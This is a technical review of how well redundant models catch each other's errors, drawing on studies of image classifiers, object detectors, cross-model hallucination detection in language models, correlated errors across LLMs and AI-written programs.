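Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, counted how often pairs of small networks agreed on the wrong digit in the 10,000 MNIST test images. A fully connected network made 160 errors. A near-copy that stored its internal signals slightly more precisely gave the same wrong digit on 112 of them, while a convolutional network did so on only 19.

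The convolutional network was much more accurate, however, with only 42 errors of its own. If it is the model under test, the choice of partner looks different:

| Second network | Same wrong digit, of 42 errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 19 | 135 |
| Convolutional, slightly more precise | 21 | 25 |

The network with the different design catches two more errors but raises more than five times as many false alarms, because it is often wrong when the first network is right. A different design is therefore not enough reason to choose a second network that is much less accurate.

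Image damage can make this imbalance worse. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, tested networks on ImageNet photographs with added patterns such as lines or water drops. Lines reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 35%, but they reduced the accuracy of DeiT, a vision transformer, only from 83% to 64%. Therefore, on at least 29% of all the images, DeiT must have been right and ResNet-50 wrong. These images account for at least 45% of ResNet-50's errors.

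The same 29% is also a problem when ResNet-50 checks DeiT, because ResNet-50 then contradicts at least 45% of DeiT's correct answers. With a gap that large, it makes more sense to use DeiT as the main model and look for a better check.

Rosales and colleagues also measured how much three networks' answers varied, with 0 meaning that all three agree. On clean images that the group got wrong, three different designs scored 0.51. Three ResNet-50 networks scored 0.46, even though their training had rewarded them for differing. Adding lines to the images raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.69. It also raised variation on images that the group got right, from 0.12 to 0.37 for the three different designs, so a threshold set on clean images would cause many more false alarms on images with lines. The study did not test altered inputs as a substitute for different networks. Flipping a photograph would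 leave the lines in place, so there is little reason to expect a flip to help as much as a network that copes better with lines.

Disagreements between separate networks are more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. Rosales and colleagues formed all 364 groups of three from 14 networks, and in most groups a majority vote was less accurate than the best member. Machida found the same on MNIST. A vote among the convolutional network, the random forest and the support vector machine would fail on 193 digits, compared with 109 for the convolutional network alone, because the two weaker models were both wrong on 170.

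### Extra camera views against extra detectors

Nagao and Machida compared the two approaches with up to five runs each. One system gave a single detector, YOLOv8n, images from as many as five cameras on a simulated car. The other gave the central camera's image to as many as five detectors of different designs. The table shows the share of objects that every run got wrong and the share that every run got right:

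| Runs | All wrong: cameras | All wrong: detectors | All right: cameras | All right: detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% | 70.4% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% | 68.7% | 62.8% |

Adding one detector reduced shared errors as much as adding four cameras. It also preserved more agreement on correct detections (72.5% compared with 68.7%), so it would have raised fewer false alarms. At two runs each, however, adding a second detector disrupted agreement on about twice as many correct detections as adding a second camera.

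The comparison probably understates what altered images could do. Nagao and Machida scored every view against the objects visible to the central camera, some of which the side cameras could not see properly. YOLOv8n's average precision was 0.52 from the centre but only 0.21 and 0.24 from the two outermost positions. A flipped or brightened copy would keep every object in view. But it can't supply new information about the scene, as a camera in a different place does.

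The benefit of a second detector also depended on which detector it was paired with. SSD, the least accurate of the five designs, belonged to both the best and the worst of the 21 pairs that Nagao and Machida tested. When they paired it with FCOS, another design, both were wrong on 7.1% of objects, compared with 15.8% when they paired it with YOLOv5n. A detector's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which errors it will expose in another.

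### The errors that altered images exposed

Altered images came closest to a second model when the second model was of an older or simpler type. Machida's traffic-sign test shows this for single additional runs. An error counts as exposed if the second run gave the correct label:

| Second run | Errors exposed, of 130 | False alarms on 2,390 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, sign shifted | 21 | 496 |
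| Same network, sign rotated | 28 | 449 |
| Random forest | 16 | 259 |
| Support vector machine | 37 | 201 |
| Fully connected network | 24 | 141 |
| Deeper convolutional network | 34 | 82 |

The rotated copy exposed more errors than the random forest or the fully connected network, but it raised 16 false alarms for each error it exposed. The deeper network raised between two and three per error exposed. Its published error count implies 61 false alarms instead of 82, which would be a better result still. Adding noise to the signs exposed only three errors.

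Combining several runs widened the gap. The shifted, rotated and noisy copies together exposed 43 errors and raised false alarms on 31% of the signs the network had read correctly. The two additional neural networks exposed 66 errors, with false alarms on 8%. Machida still recommends trying altered inputs before building more models, because the test requires so few resources.

On handwritten digits, the altered copies fell behind mainly on sixes and nines. The published rates for each digit give the number of errors that remained when none of the additional runs produced the right answer:

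| Digits | Original errors | Left after three altered copies | Left after two more networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixes | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| Nines | 28 | 11 | 2 |
| The other eight digits | 59 | 17 | 21 |

On the other eight digits, the altered copies exposed slightly more errors than the additional networks did. They also needed one more run and raised 647 false alarms on those digits, compared with 105 for the networks. The difference between 17 and 21 could easily be chance, and splitting the digits after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast. But the gap on sixes and nines is large: the altered copies missed 26 errors and the networks missed 8. An overall repeat rate can therefore hide classes for which a transformation barely works.

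Doran and Reif's test with rotated eights shows how easily a transformation can seem more effective than it is. Their convolutional network misread 11 eights, so they rotated each one through a full circle in one-degree steps. The network read each correctly at some angle, and about ten of the 11 at around 340 degrees, or 20 degrees in the opposite direction. But they found that angle by looking at the errors, and they did not measure how many correctly read eights the network would misread after the same rotation.

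Machida's network also misread 11 eights. Machida turned each image 20 degrees clockwise, which corrected five of them and caused false alarms on 51 of the 963 eights that the network had read correctly.

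## Reworded questions against other language models

A user can put a question to a different language model, instead of rewording it, and compare the two answers. Several studies have compared this check with one that uses only the model under test. In most of them, the single-model check was resampling, which means asking the same question again. They show what a second model adds to resampling, but not whether rewording would have added as much. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also tested rewording, so it offers the most direct comparison. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier.

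### Rewording and a second model in the same test

SAC3 has three stages:

1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any that it judges to have a different meaning.
2. The tested model answers each rewording once. A second model answers each rewording too, and also answers the original question.
3. A language model compares every new question and answer with the original question and answer. The warning score is the share of the new pairs that differ in meaning from the original pair.

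Comparing question-answer pairs avoids false alarms when a rewording reverses the answer. For example, "Yes" in reply to "Is 3,691 a prime number?" means the same as "No" in reply to "Does 3,691 have any divisors other than 1 and itself?"

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and used two open models, Falcon-7B and Guanaco-33B, as the second model. Two of their tests had yes-or-no answers: whether a number is prime, and whether a given US state ever had a senator who attended a given college. The other two were open-ended, with 250 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. In the table, the yes-or-no columns give the share of wrong answers caught at a fixed threshold, and the open-ended columns give AUROC:

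| Check | Answers compared | Primes | Senators | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, same question | 10 | 48% | 30% | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5, reworded | up to 10 | 93% | 97% | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Falcon-7B, mostly reworded | up to 11 | 90% | 21% | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Guanaco-33B, mostly reworded | up to 11 | 94% | 46% | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| GPT-3.5 and Guanaco-33B | up to 21 | 99% | 86% | 0.870 | 0.772 |

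Rewording beat resampling on all four tests. Neither rewording questions for GPT-3.5 nor asking another model, Guanaco, was consistently better. Guanaco's AUROC was 0.067 higher on HotpotQA, while GPT-3.5's was 0.045 higher on Natural Questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Guanaco outperformed GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, but GPT-3.5 was competitive on Natural Questions. With 250 questions, each AUROC is uncertain by roughly ±0.05, so both differences could be partly chance. Using both models took about twice as many answers and did no better on the open-ended questions than the better of the two alone.

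The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model. The second model received the rewordings as well as the original question, and Zhang and colleagues don't report its results on the original question alone. The tests with the second model therefore resemble Machida's system with two models and two inputs.

The yes-or-no results are weaker evidence than they look. Every number in the first test was prime, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves. A model that tended to say yes to the rewordings would catch most of these errors even if it couldn't recognise a prime. The correct answer about senators was always no, and both second models refused to answer many of those questions. Both columns come from tests that contained only wrong answers, so they don't measure false alarms.

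On the open-ended questions, rewording also outperformed resampling with two other models, by 0.07 to 0.08 for GPT-4 and 0.05 to 0.07 for PaLM 2. Zhang and colleagues did not pair either with a second model.

### The limit of one model's agreement with itself

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the best AUROC that any method could get from resampling alone. They drew ten answers to the same question from one model. An entailment model then estimated how strongly each answer implied each of the others, producing a ten-by-ten table. Semantic entropy, kernel language entropy and the average disagreement between pairs each turn this table into a single score.

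Xue and colleagues trained a small graph convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to tables of pairwise relations, to find a formula instead of choosing one themselves. The network received many such tables, each labeled to show whether the model's answer was wrong, and learned to predict the label. Its AUROC on new examples is the estimated ceiling. In all six combinations of three models and two question sets, the best existing formula came close to this ceiling, although which formula was best varied.

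The true ceiling may be higher, because a different network or more training data might produce a better formula. The ceiling also applies only to answers to the same question. Rewording the question leads to different answers and so to a different table, which may contain more information. Xue and colleagues mention that a user could add rewording to their method but did not test this.

They then added a second table, which compared the ten answers from the tested model with ten from another model. A network trained on both tables had a clearly higher AUROC. A simple weighted average came close to this higher ceiling:

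score = (1 − λ) × disagreement within the tested model + λ × disagreement between the two models

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses with labelled examples. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the method that Xue and colleagues recommend raised AUROC, averaged over the tested models, by up to 0.10 on SQuAD (a set of general-knowledge questions), 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions.

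Using a second model took more computation, since it supplied ten extra answers and was often much larger. If the tested model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, the extra answers take ten times as much computation as the original ones. A user with enough computation to do that for every question might do better to use the larger model's answers instead.

A smaller second model can still expose an error. In one example, Llama-3-70B was asked ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. Mixtral-8x7B named Rea all ten times. The disagreement within Llama's answers was only 0.183, because few pairs differ in a 9–1 split, but the disagreement between the two models was 0.922.

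### Ten answers from one model or two from each of five

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh and colleagues kept the number of answers equal. The single-model check was again resampling, with ten answers from the tested model. The alternative used two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from different developers. Its score was the average difference in meaning between the tested model's answers and those of the five models, measured with embeddings. Each of the five took a turn as the tested model, and the table gives the average AUROC:

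| Task | Ten answers, one model | Two answers, five models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.733 | 0.151 |
| CoQA | 0.659 | 0.800 | 0.141 |
| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 0.742 | 0.867 | 0.125 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.707 | 0.104 |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.727 | 0.051 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 | 0.043 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.753 | 0.037 |
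| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.034 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.032 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.557 | 0.024 |

The HotpotQA result is the most reliable of the large gains. Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 questions per task, and each model got 29 to 42 of the HotpotQA questions wrong. On CoQA and translation, the models made only three to nine errors each, so those AUROCs are very imprecise. The translation figures are averages of the individual models' results. Another table in the paper gives 0.315 and 0.384, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

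On TriviaQA, sampling more answers from one model worked less well than using several models. Increasing the number of resampled answers from five to 20 raised the average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77, while five answers from five different models reached 0.89. However, ten answers from five models scored 0.87 in this test but 0.82 in the main results, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Part of the variation may come from how the scores compare answers. When an entailment model replaced embeddings on TriviaQA, resampling stayed at 0.77 but the five-model score rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Different models often word the same answer differently, and comparing embeddings may count some of those differences as disagreement.

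Larger commercial models showed the same tendency on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still close to chance.

Rewording might have produced some of these gains without the other models. Across the ten tasks, using five models improved on resampling by an average of 0.07. In SAC3, rewording also improved on resampling by 0.07 on both sets of open-ended questions, but in Wang and Zhang's benchmark the improvement was only about 0.01 when both checks used embeddings. Wang and Zhang's smaller figure is probably safer to plan with, because they used newer models and twice as many questions per dataset. If SAC3's result is more representative, rewording could nearly match a group of models.

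### Why other models help most with confident errors

Resampling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when a model always repeats itself. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times to each of two questions, and only the first answer is right. Its disagreement with itself is 0 on both. If other models mostly agree with its first answer but not its second, the disagreement between models might be 0.1 on the first question and 0.6 on the second, and that difference reveals the error.

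If a model's answers vary when the question is reworded, the user has a warning without consulting other models. Other models are often uncertain about the same question, so they may disagree with the tested model even when it is right. Their disagreement therefore adds less information.

Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all their tasks and subtracted the tested model's disagreement with itself from its disagreement with the other models. Among the third of answers on which the tested model was most consistent, this difference was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. The contrast was weaker in the other two thirds. It was also clear among the most consistent 5% of answers. A user who calls a second model only when the first one gives inconsistent answers would leave these answers unchecked.

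They also tried replacing other developers' models with copies of the tested model that had random noise in their weights. Each copy kept the dominant components of every weight matrix and had noise added to the rest. These copies sometimes improved on resampling, but overall they helped less than separately trained models did. The paper shows this result only in a chart. A noisy copy changes the model's weights rather than the question, but like a transformed rerun, it keeps most of what the original model learned, so a false belief acquired in training may well survive.

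### A second model that reads the answer

A second model can also evaluate the first one's answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. *Cross-model perplexity* summarises how improbable the answer is under the second model. If p is the probability of a token, then

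cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Suppose an answer has two tokens. If the second model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is 1.18. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, which is a much stronger sign of an error.

*Cross-model entropy* comes from the same pass through the second model. It measures how widely the second model spreads its probability over the possible tokens at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose. An answer can have low perplexity and high entropy if its tokens are the most likely of many plausible ones.

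Gorbett and Jana compared these scores with two others. One lets the second model answer the question itself and checks whether the answers match. The other is resampling, with ten answers from the first model scored by semantic entropy. They did not test rewording. The table gives the average AUROC over pairs of models, and TriviaQA appears both with and without a passage that the model could consult:

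| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model reads the answer, perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model reads the answer, entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Second model gives its own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| First model answers ten times | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

One answer from the second model was a better check than ten from the first on three of the four tests, and slightly worse on TriviaQA without a passage. The averages include only pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over 5 percentage points, which favours the second model. In the most extreme pair, the first model solved 5% of the GSM8K problems and the second solved 90%, so there would be no reason to use the first model's answers.

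The pattern is similar when both models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. For those pairs, the second model's own answer had an average AUROC of 0.919 on GSM8K, against 0.834 for resampling. On TriviaQA without a passage, resampling remained slightly ahead, at 0.846 against 0.825.

Having a second model read an answer takes much less computation than having it write one, but this method worked poorly on GSM8K, where the models wrote out their reasoning. After reading faulty reasoning, the second model may assign a high probability to the wrong result that follows from it. Scoring only the final number did not help, and it made perplexity slightly less useful in a related test that used the scores to decide which questions to send to the stronger model.

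Asking the second model directly whether the answer was right worked even less well on the three tests other than GSM8K. The probability it assigned to "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 on those tests and 0.60 on GSM8K. The models were small, so the result may not apply to a more capable judge.

Perplexity did worse than chance for one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions with passages had an AUROC of 0.42. The entropy of Mistral's own token probabilities, which requires no second model, reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share. They also warn that perplexity can penalise a correct answer merely because the second model would have phrased it differently.

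On MMLU, a second model from another family did not need to be much more accurate than the first, since the accuracy gap between them had almost no correlation with AUROC (0.12). On TriviaQA with passages, the correlation was 0.63, so a more knowledgeable second model helped. The tests did not include a second model that was less accurate than the first.

### Many valid answers and weaker second models

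Disagreement between models is a good warning only if correct answers tend to match. Two good summaries of the same article may emphasise different facts, and a question about a misconception may have several truthful answers. On XSum and TruthfulQA, the difference Hamidieh and colleagues calculated had AUROCs of only 0.53 and 0.54 on its own. It worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, though the correlation of 0.72 is based on at most ten tasks.

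Checking the most accurate model in a group against the others can be worse at detecting its errors than resampling it. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, with 69% of its answers correct, but using the group instead of resampling reduced AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Qwen2.5-7B was far more accurate than the others on XSum, and its AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.819 to 0.811. The group did worse than resampling in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task. Most of these differences were small, but AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B also fell by about 0.10 on Natural Questions, where it was not the most accurate model.

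Weaker models can still help. On TriviaQA, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved the detection of errors made by the substantially stronger Qwen2.5-32B. Xue and colleagues found that the improvement depends on how much weight the weaker model gets. When they used Llama-2-13B to check Llama-3-70B, AUROC rose and then fell as they consulted the weaker model on more questions. With a moderate weight, the weaker model exposed some errors without its own mistakes causing too many false alarms.

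### When the best single model beats a mixture

Every answer taken from a second model could instead have come from the best model available. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) compared these two options in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*. They formed teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 sets of questions. Each team produced about 40 answers per question, divided equally among its members, and the researchers used semantic entropy over all the answers as the warning score. For comparison, a single member of the team produced the same number of answers, again by resampling and not rewording.

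The result depended on which models were in the team. Among teams whose members were both strong and similar in ability, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member run repeatedly on its own. The figure was 81% for teams chosen only for high average ability and 68% for teams chosen only for similar ability.

Even for the strong, similar teams, the average gain over the best member was only 1.8%, which would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.815. The gain over the median member was 5.6%. This second figure is more relevant to a user who doesn't know which model is best for a task, because finding out requires labelled examples or a relevant benchmark.

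A team's AUROC measures how well the team detects errors in its most common answer, not in any one member's answer. The AUROC is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a second model would catch errors for a user who keeps one model's answers.

Weaker members did the most harm on questions the team got right, because they were more likely to contradict the correct answer, which raised the entropy and made that answer look suspect. Single-model groups were also more reliable overall in the code-writing test by Nogueira and colleagues.

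In a mixture of models, the rest can also outvote the only one that answers correctly. Till and colleagues consider this a particular risk on specialised topics, where the other models may have learned the same mistake from their training data. They expect repeated runs of one model to be better more often when the task is narrow and the user already knows which model is best at it, but they did not test this separately.

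A team's advantage became more reliable as its members became stronger. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model tends to repeat the same plausible mistake, which makes resampling less effective. They also cite evidence that stronger models share more of their mistakes with each other, which would reduce the benefit of mixing them.

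## How often independent models make the same mistake

Even language models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts, and more accurate models do so more often. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

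### Matching wrong answers

When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions. If a question has k options and models pick wrong ones at random, two wrong answers match with probability 1/(k − 1). Helm's questions have four options, so chance would give 33%. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten, and chance would give 13%.

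Random picking is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that 80% of the models that fail a four-option question choose one tempting option and 10% choose each of the other two wrong ones. Two models that fail independently will then choose the same wrong option 66% of the time. The 60% on Helm therefore doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from a common source, but comparing their answers misses a shared mistake whatever its cause.

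A user also needs to know how often the second model is right when the first is wrong. An appendix to the paper provides data for estimating this. Among the Helm questions that at least one of two typical models got wrong, both chose the same wrong option on 24%. Suppose that two equally accurate models each get 100 questions wrong. They match both the 60% and the 24% if they both get about 57 of the same questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on 34 of them. Comparing the models would then catch 66 of the first model's errors, miss 34 and raise 43 false alarms. The same calculation for the Hugging Face questions gives 70 errors caught, 30 missed and 25 false alarms.

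The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often. For two Helm models one standard deviation above average in accuracy, the share of matching wrong answers rises from 60% to 74%, and the estimated number of missed errors rises from 34 to 45 in 100. On the Hugging Face questions, missed errors rise only from 30 to 33 in 100. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and also found that mistakes become more similar as ability rises.

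Part of this trend may come from the questions. Accurate models fail mainly on the hardest ones, where a wrong option may be close to the truth. They are also marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so two models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures, because when many models choose from a short list, one will often guess correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested models from 21 providers on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. With the options shown, each of 130 questions had a correct answer from at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the options, all the models tested failed the same 10 of 79 questions. However, Chen's count of joint failures doesn't distinguish between questions where the models gave the same wrong answer and questions where their wrong answers differed.

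### When a vote fails but disagreement still helps

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions that legal experts had checked. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with Helm's 60%, because if it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model failed counts as 100%.

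A majority vote among the 15 models had an accuracy of 0.843, better than 11 of the models but worse than the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus.

That conclusion applies to choosing an answer by vote, but a warning needs only one model to disagree. The vote was wrong on 48 questions, and on 43 of them at least one model had the right answer. Gemini was wrong on 29 questions, and on at least 24 of them another model contradicted it with the right answer.

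Flagging every disagreement among the 15 models would cause many false alarms. All 15 were right on only 95 questions, so this would flag 181 of Gemini's 276 correct answers. Checking Gemini against only one other model would cause far fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, got 40 questions wrong, so it could raise at most 40. It would catch only the Gemini errors that it didn't repeat.

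Some shared errors came from the questions themselves. All the models failed the same five questions. In two of these, the right option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a more concrete option instead. One question relied on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. Adding another model would be unlikely to help with most of these.

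Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The published figures imply that the models gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of the 51, so comparing their answers would still have flagged the other 22. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

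### Redundant programs written by AI

The two 2026 studies of AI-written programs show how much the benefit depends on which versions are combined. In Ron and colleagues' repetition of the Knight and Leveson experiment, 21 of the 48 accepted programs failed at least once. The reported correlations imply that 16 of these 21 failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. Of those 16, eight were written in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal.

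Suppose a user has one of those 16 programs and checks it against another of the 48, chosen at random. There is a 32% chance that the second program has the same 419 failures, in which case the comparison will probably miss them all, and a 57% chance that it is one of the 27 programs that never failed, which would expose every one. Using a different coding tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 65% of those from the same tool failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools.

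If the programs had failed independently, voting among three would have reduced the mean number of failures per million inputs from 387 to about 0.3. Voting actually reduced it to 131, a fall 66% as large. However, one very poor program accounts for 218 of the original 387, and voting easily removes such isolated failures, so the result looks better than it would for a typical group of programs.

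Nogueira and colleagues found that mixed groups achieved 44% of the possible gain on average, but results varied widely between pairs of models. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% with three versions and 69% with five. For one pair of weak models, a vote among five versions was less reliable than the average version. Even the strongest pair scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored alone.

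In this study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. Weaker models often made the same simple mistake, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that failed in this way, and the strongest models wrote none. The kind of task may explain the difference between the studies, because strong models can avoid such mistakes when programming, but on multiple-choice tests they face the same few tempting options as weaker models.

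Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them came from a single misunderstanding. They regard this diversity as an illusion. The different patterns still help catch errors, though, because two programs that misunderstand a problem in the same way will disagree if they fail on different inputs. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, where a check may matter most.

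### Are all language models one version?

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and by similar methods, so one view is that consulting a second model is little better than asking the first again. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) supports this view, describing GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as "in effect, a single oracle with noise". On 568 forecasting questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

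Kohli's result points the same way. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

However, by the same formula, two judges are worth 1.44 independent votes, so the second adds 0.44, while the last four of the nine together add only about 0.2. A second model therefore adds much less than an independent one would, but much more than a ninth model does.

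If all models really were one version, a second model would repeat errors as often as a second sample from the same model. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.906 and 0.591 for rough numerical estimates. If all the errors have the same spread, the typical gap between two estimates is proportional to √(1 − r). The gap is then about twice as large between two different models as between two samples from one model, which makes an error easier to notice.

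Neither comparison includes a reworded question. In the nearest evidence, Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing prompting strategies made almost no difference. But they changed only the advice on how to solve each problem, not the problem statement, so rewording the problem might work better.

The one-version view is most accurate for errors that every model makes. Chen describes these with a simple model. On a fraction c of questions, all the models fail together. On the rest, each fails independently with probability a. The chance that all m models fail is

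c + (1 − c) × aᵐ

If c is 5% and a is 20%, one model fails on 24% of questions, two fail together on 8.8%, and ten fail together on 5.0%. The second model therefore removes most of the failures that adding models can remove, and the next eight remove very little. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 of Chen's models failed the same 5.2% of questions. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so a user who relies on pairwise figures will underestimate how often a large group fails together. Pairwise figures are sufficient for exactly two models.

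### Predicting which models fail together

Since some pairs overlap much less than others, it would help to identify them without labelled data. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this by compressing the models' writing. A compression program stores repeated patterns only once, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space together than two unrelated ones. Their method has four steps:

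1. Each model answers 100 open-ended prompts 50 times.
2. A program compresses answers from two models separately and together. If C is the compressed size, the distance between answers x and y is [C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y).
3. The program shuffles the characters of each answer (strictly, its bytes) and measures the distances again. The shuffled texts keep the same character frequencies but lose their order.
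4. A regression removes the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance explains. The remainder is the score for the pair.

For example, if two answers compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,900 together, the distance is 900/1,200, or 0.75.

Tieman and Markou compared these scores with the errors of 38 models on ten sets of questions not used in the scoring. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, then subtracted the matches expected from each model's error rate and how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, which is still above chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict lower shared failure, which was about 0.14 for both the most similar and the most different pairs by that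 measure.

More distant models tended to share fewer failures, but the relationship was weak. After adjustment for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.216. It was negative on all ten sets of questions, but the confidence interval excluded zero on only four. Without the shuffling step, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models makes a system more reliable. For now, the score might help narrow a long list of candidates, but it can't replace a test on labelled questions.

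### Choosing a second model

The common advice is to pick a second model that differs from the first in as many ways as possible. The evidence for each kind of difference varies:

| Difference | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Developer | Matching wrong answers fell by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm (Kim and colleagues). Error correlation was lower by 0.07 on one set of questions and 0.02 on another (Chen). |
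| Base architecture | Matching wrong answers fell by 8 points on the Hugging Face questions (Kim and colleagues). |
| Size | Matching wrong answers fell by 2 points for each standard deviation of difference in size (Kim and colleagues). |
| Training data | None of these studies measured it. |

Changing developer makes less difference than many users might expect. In the study of numerical estimates by small models, pairs from the same family were not detectably more correlated than other pairs. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that ability mattered more than vendor. Their result is weak evidence about shared errors, however, because they measured agreement on all answers, including correct ones. Two models with accuracies of 0.905 and 0.869 must agree on at least 77% of questions, even if they never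 make the same mistake.

Somewhat better evidence links shared ancestry to shared mistakes. Models with the same architecture don't always descend from one another, but many of the Hugging Face models are adapted from the same base models. On Helm, when a Llama model that accepts images and an earlier text-only Llama model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, so either would be a very poor check on the other.

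Public information about how models are related can also be incomplete. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A user who relied on the company names could have paid for both, expecting their errors to be independent.

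A sensible shortlist starts with models about as accurate as the first, because a much weaker model raises more false alarms. It leaves out any that share the first model's base model. When developers publish little about their training data, a user can't know how much of it two models share.

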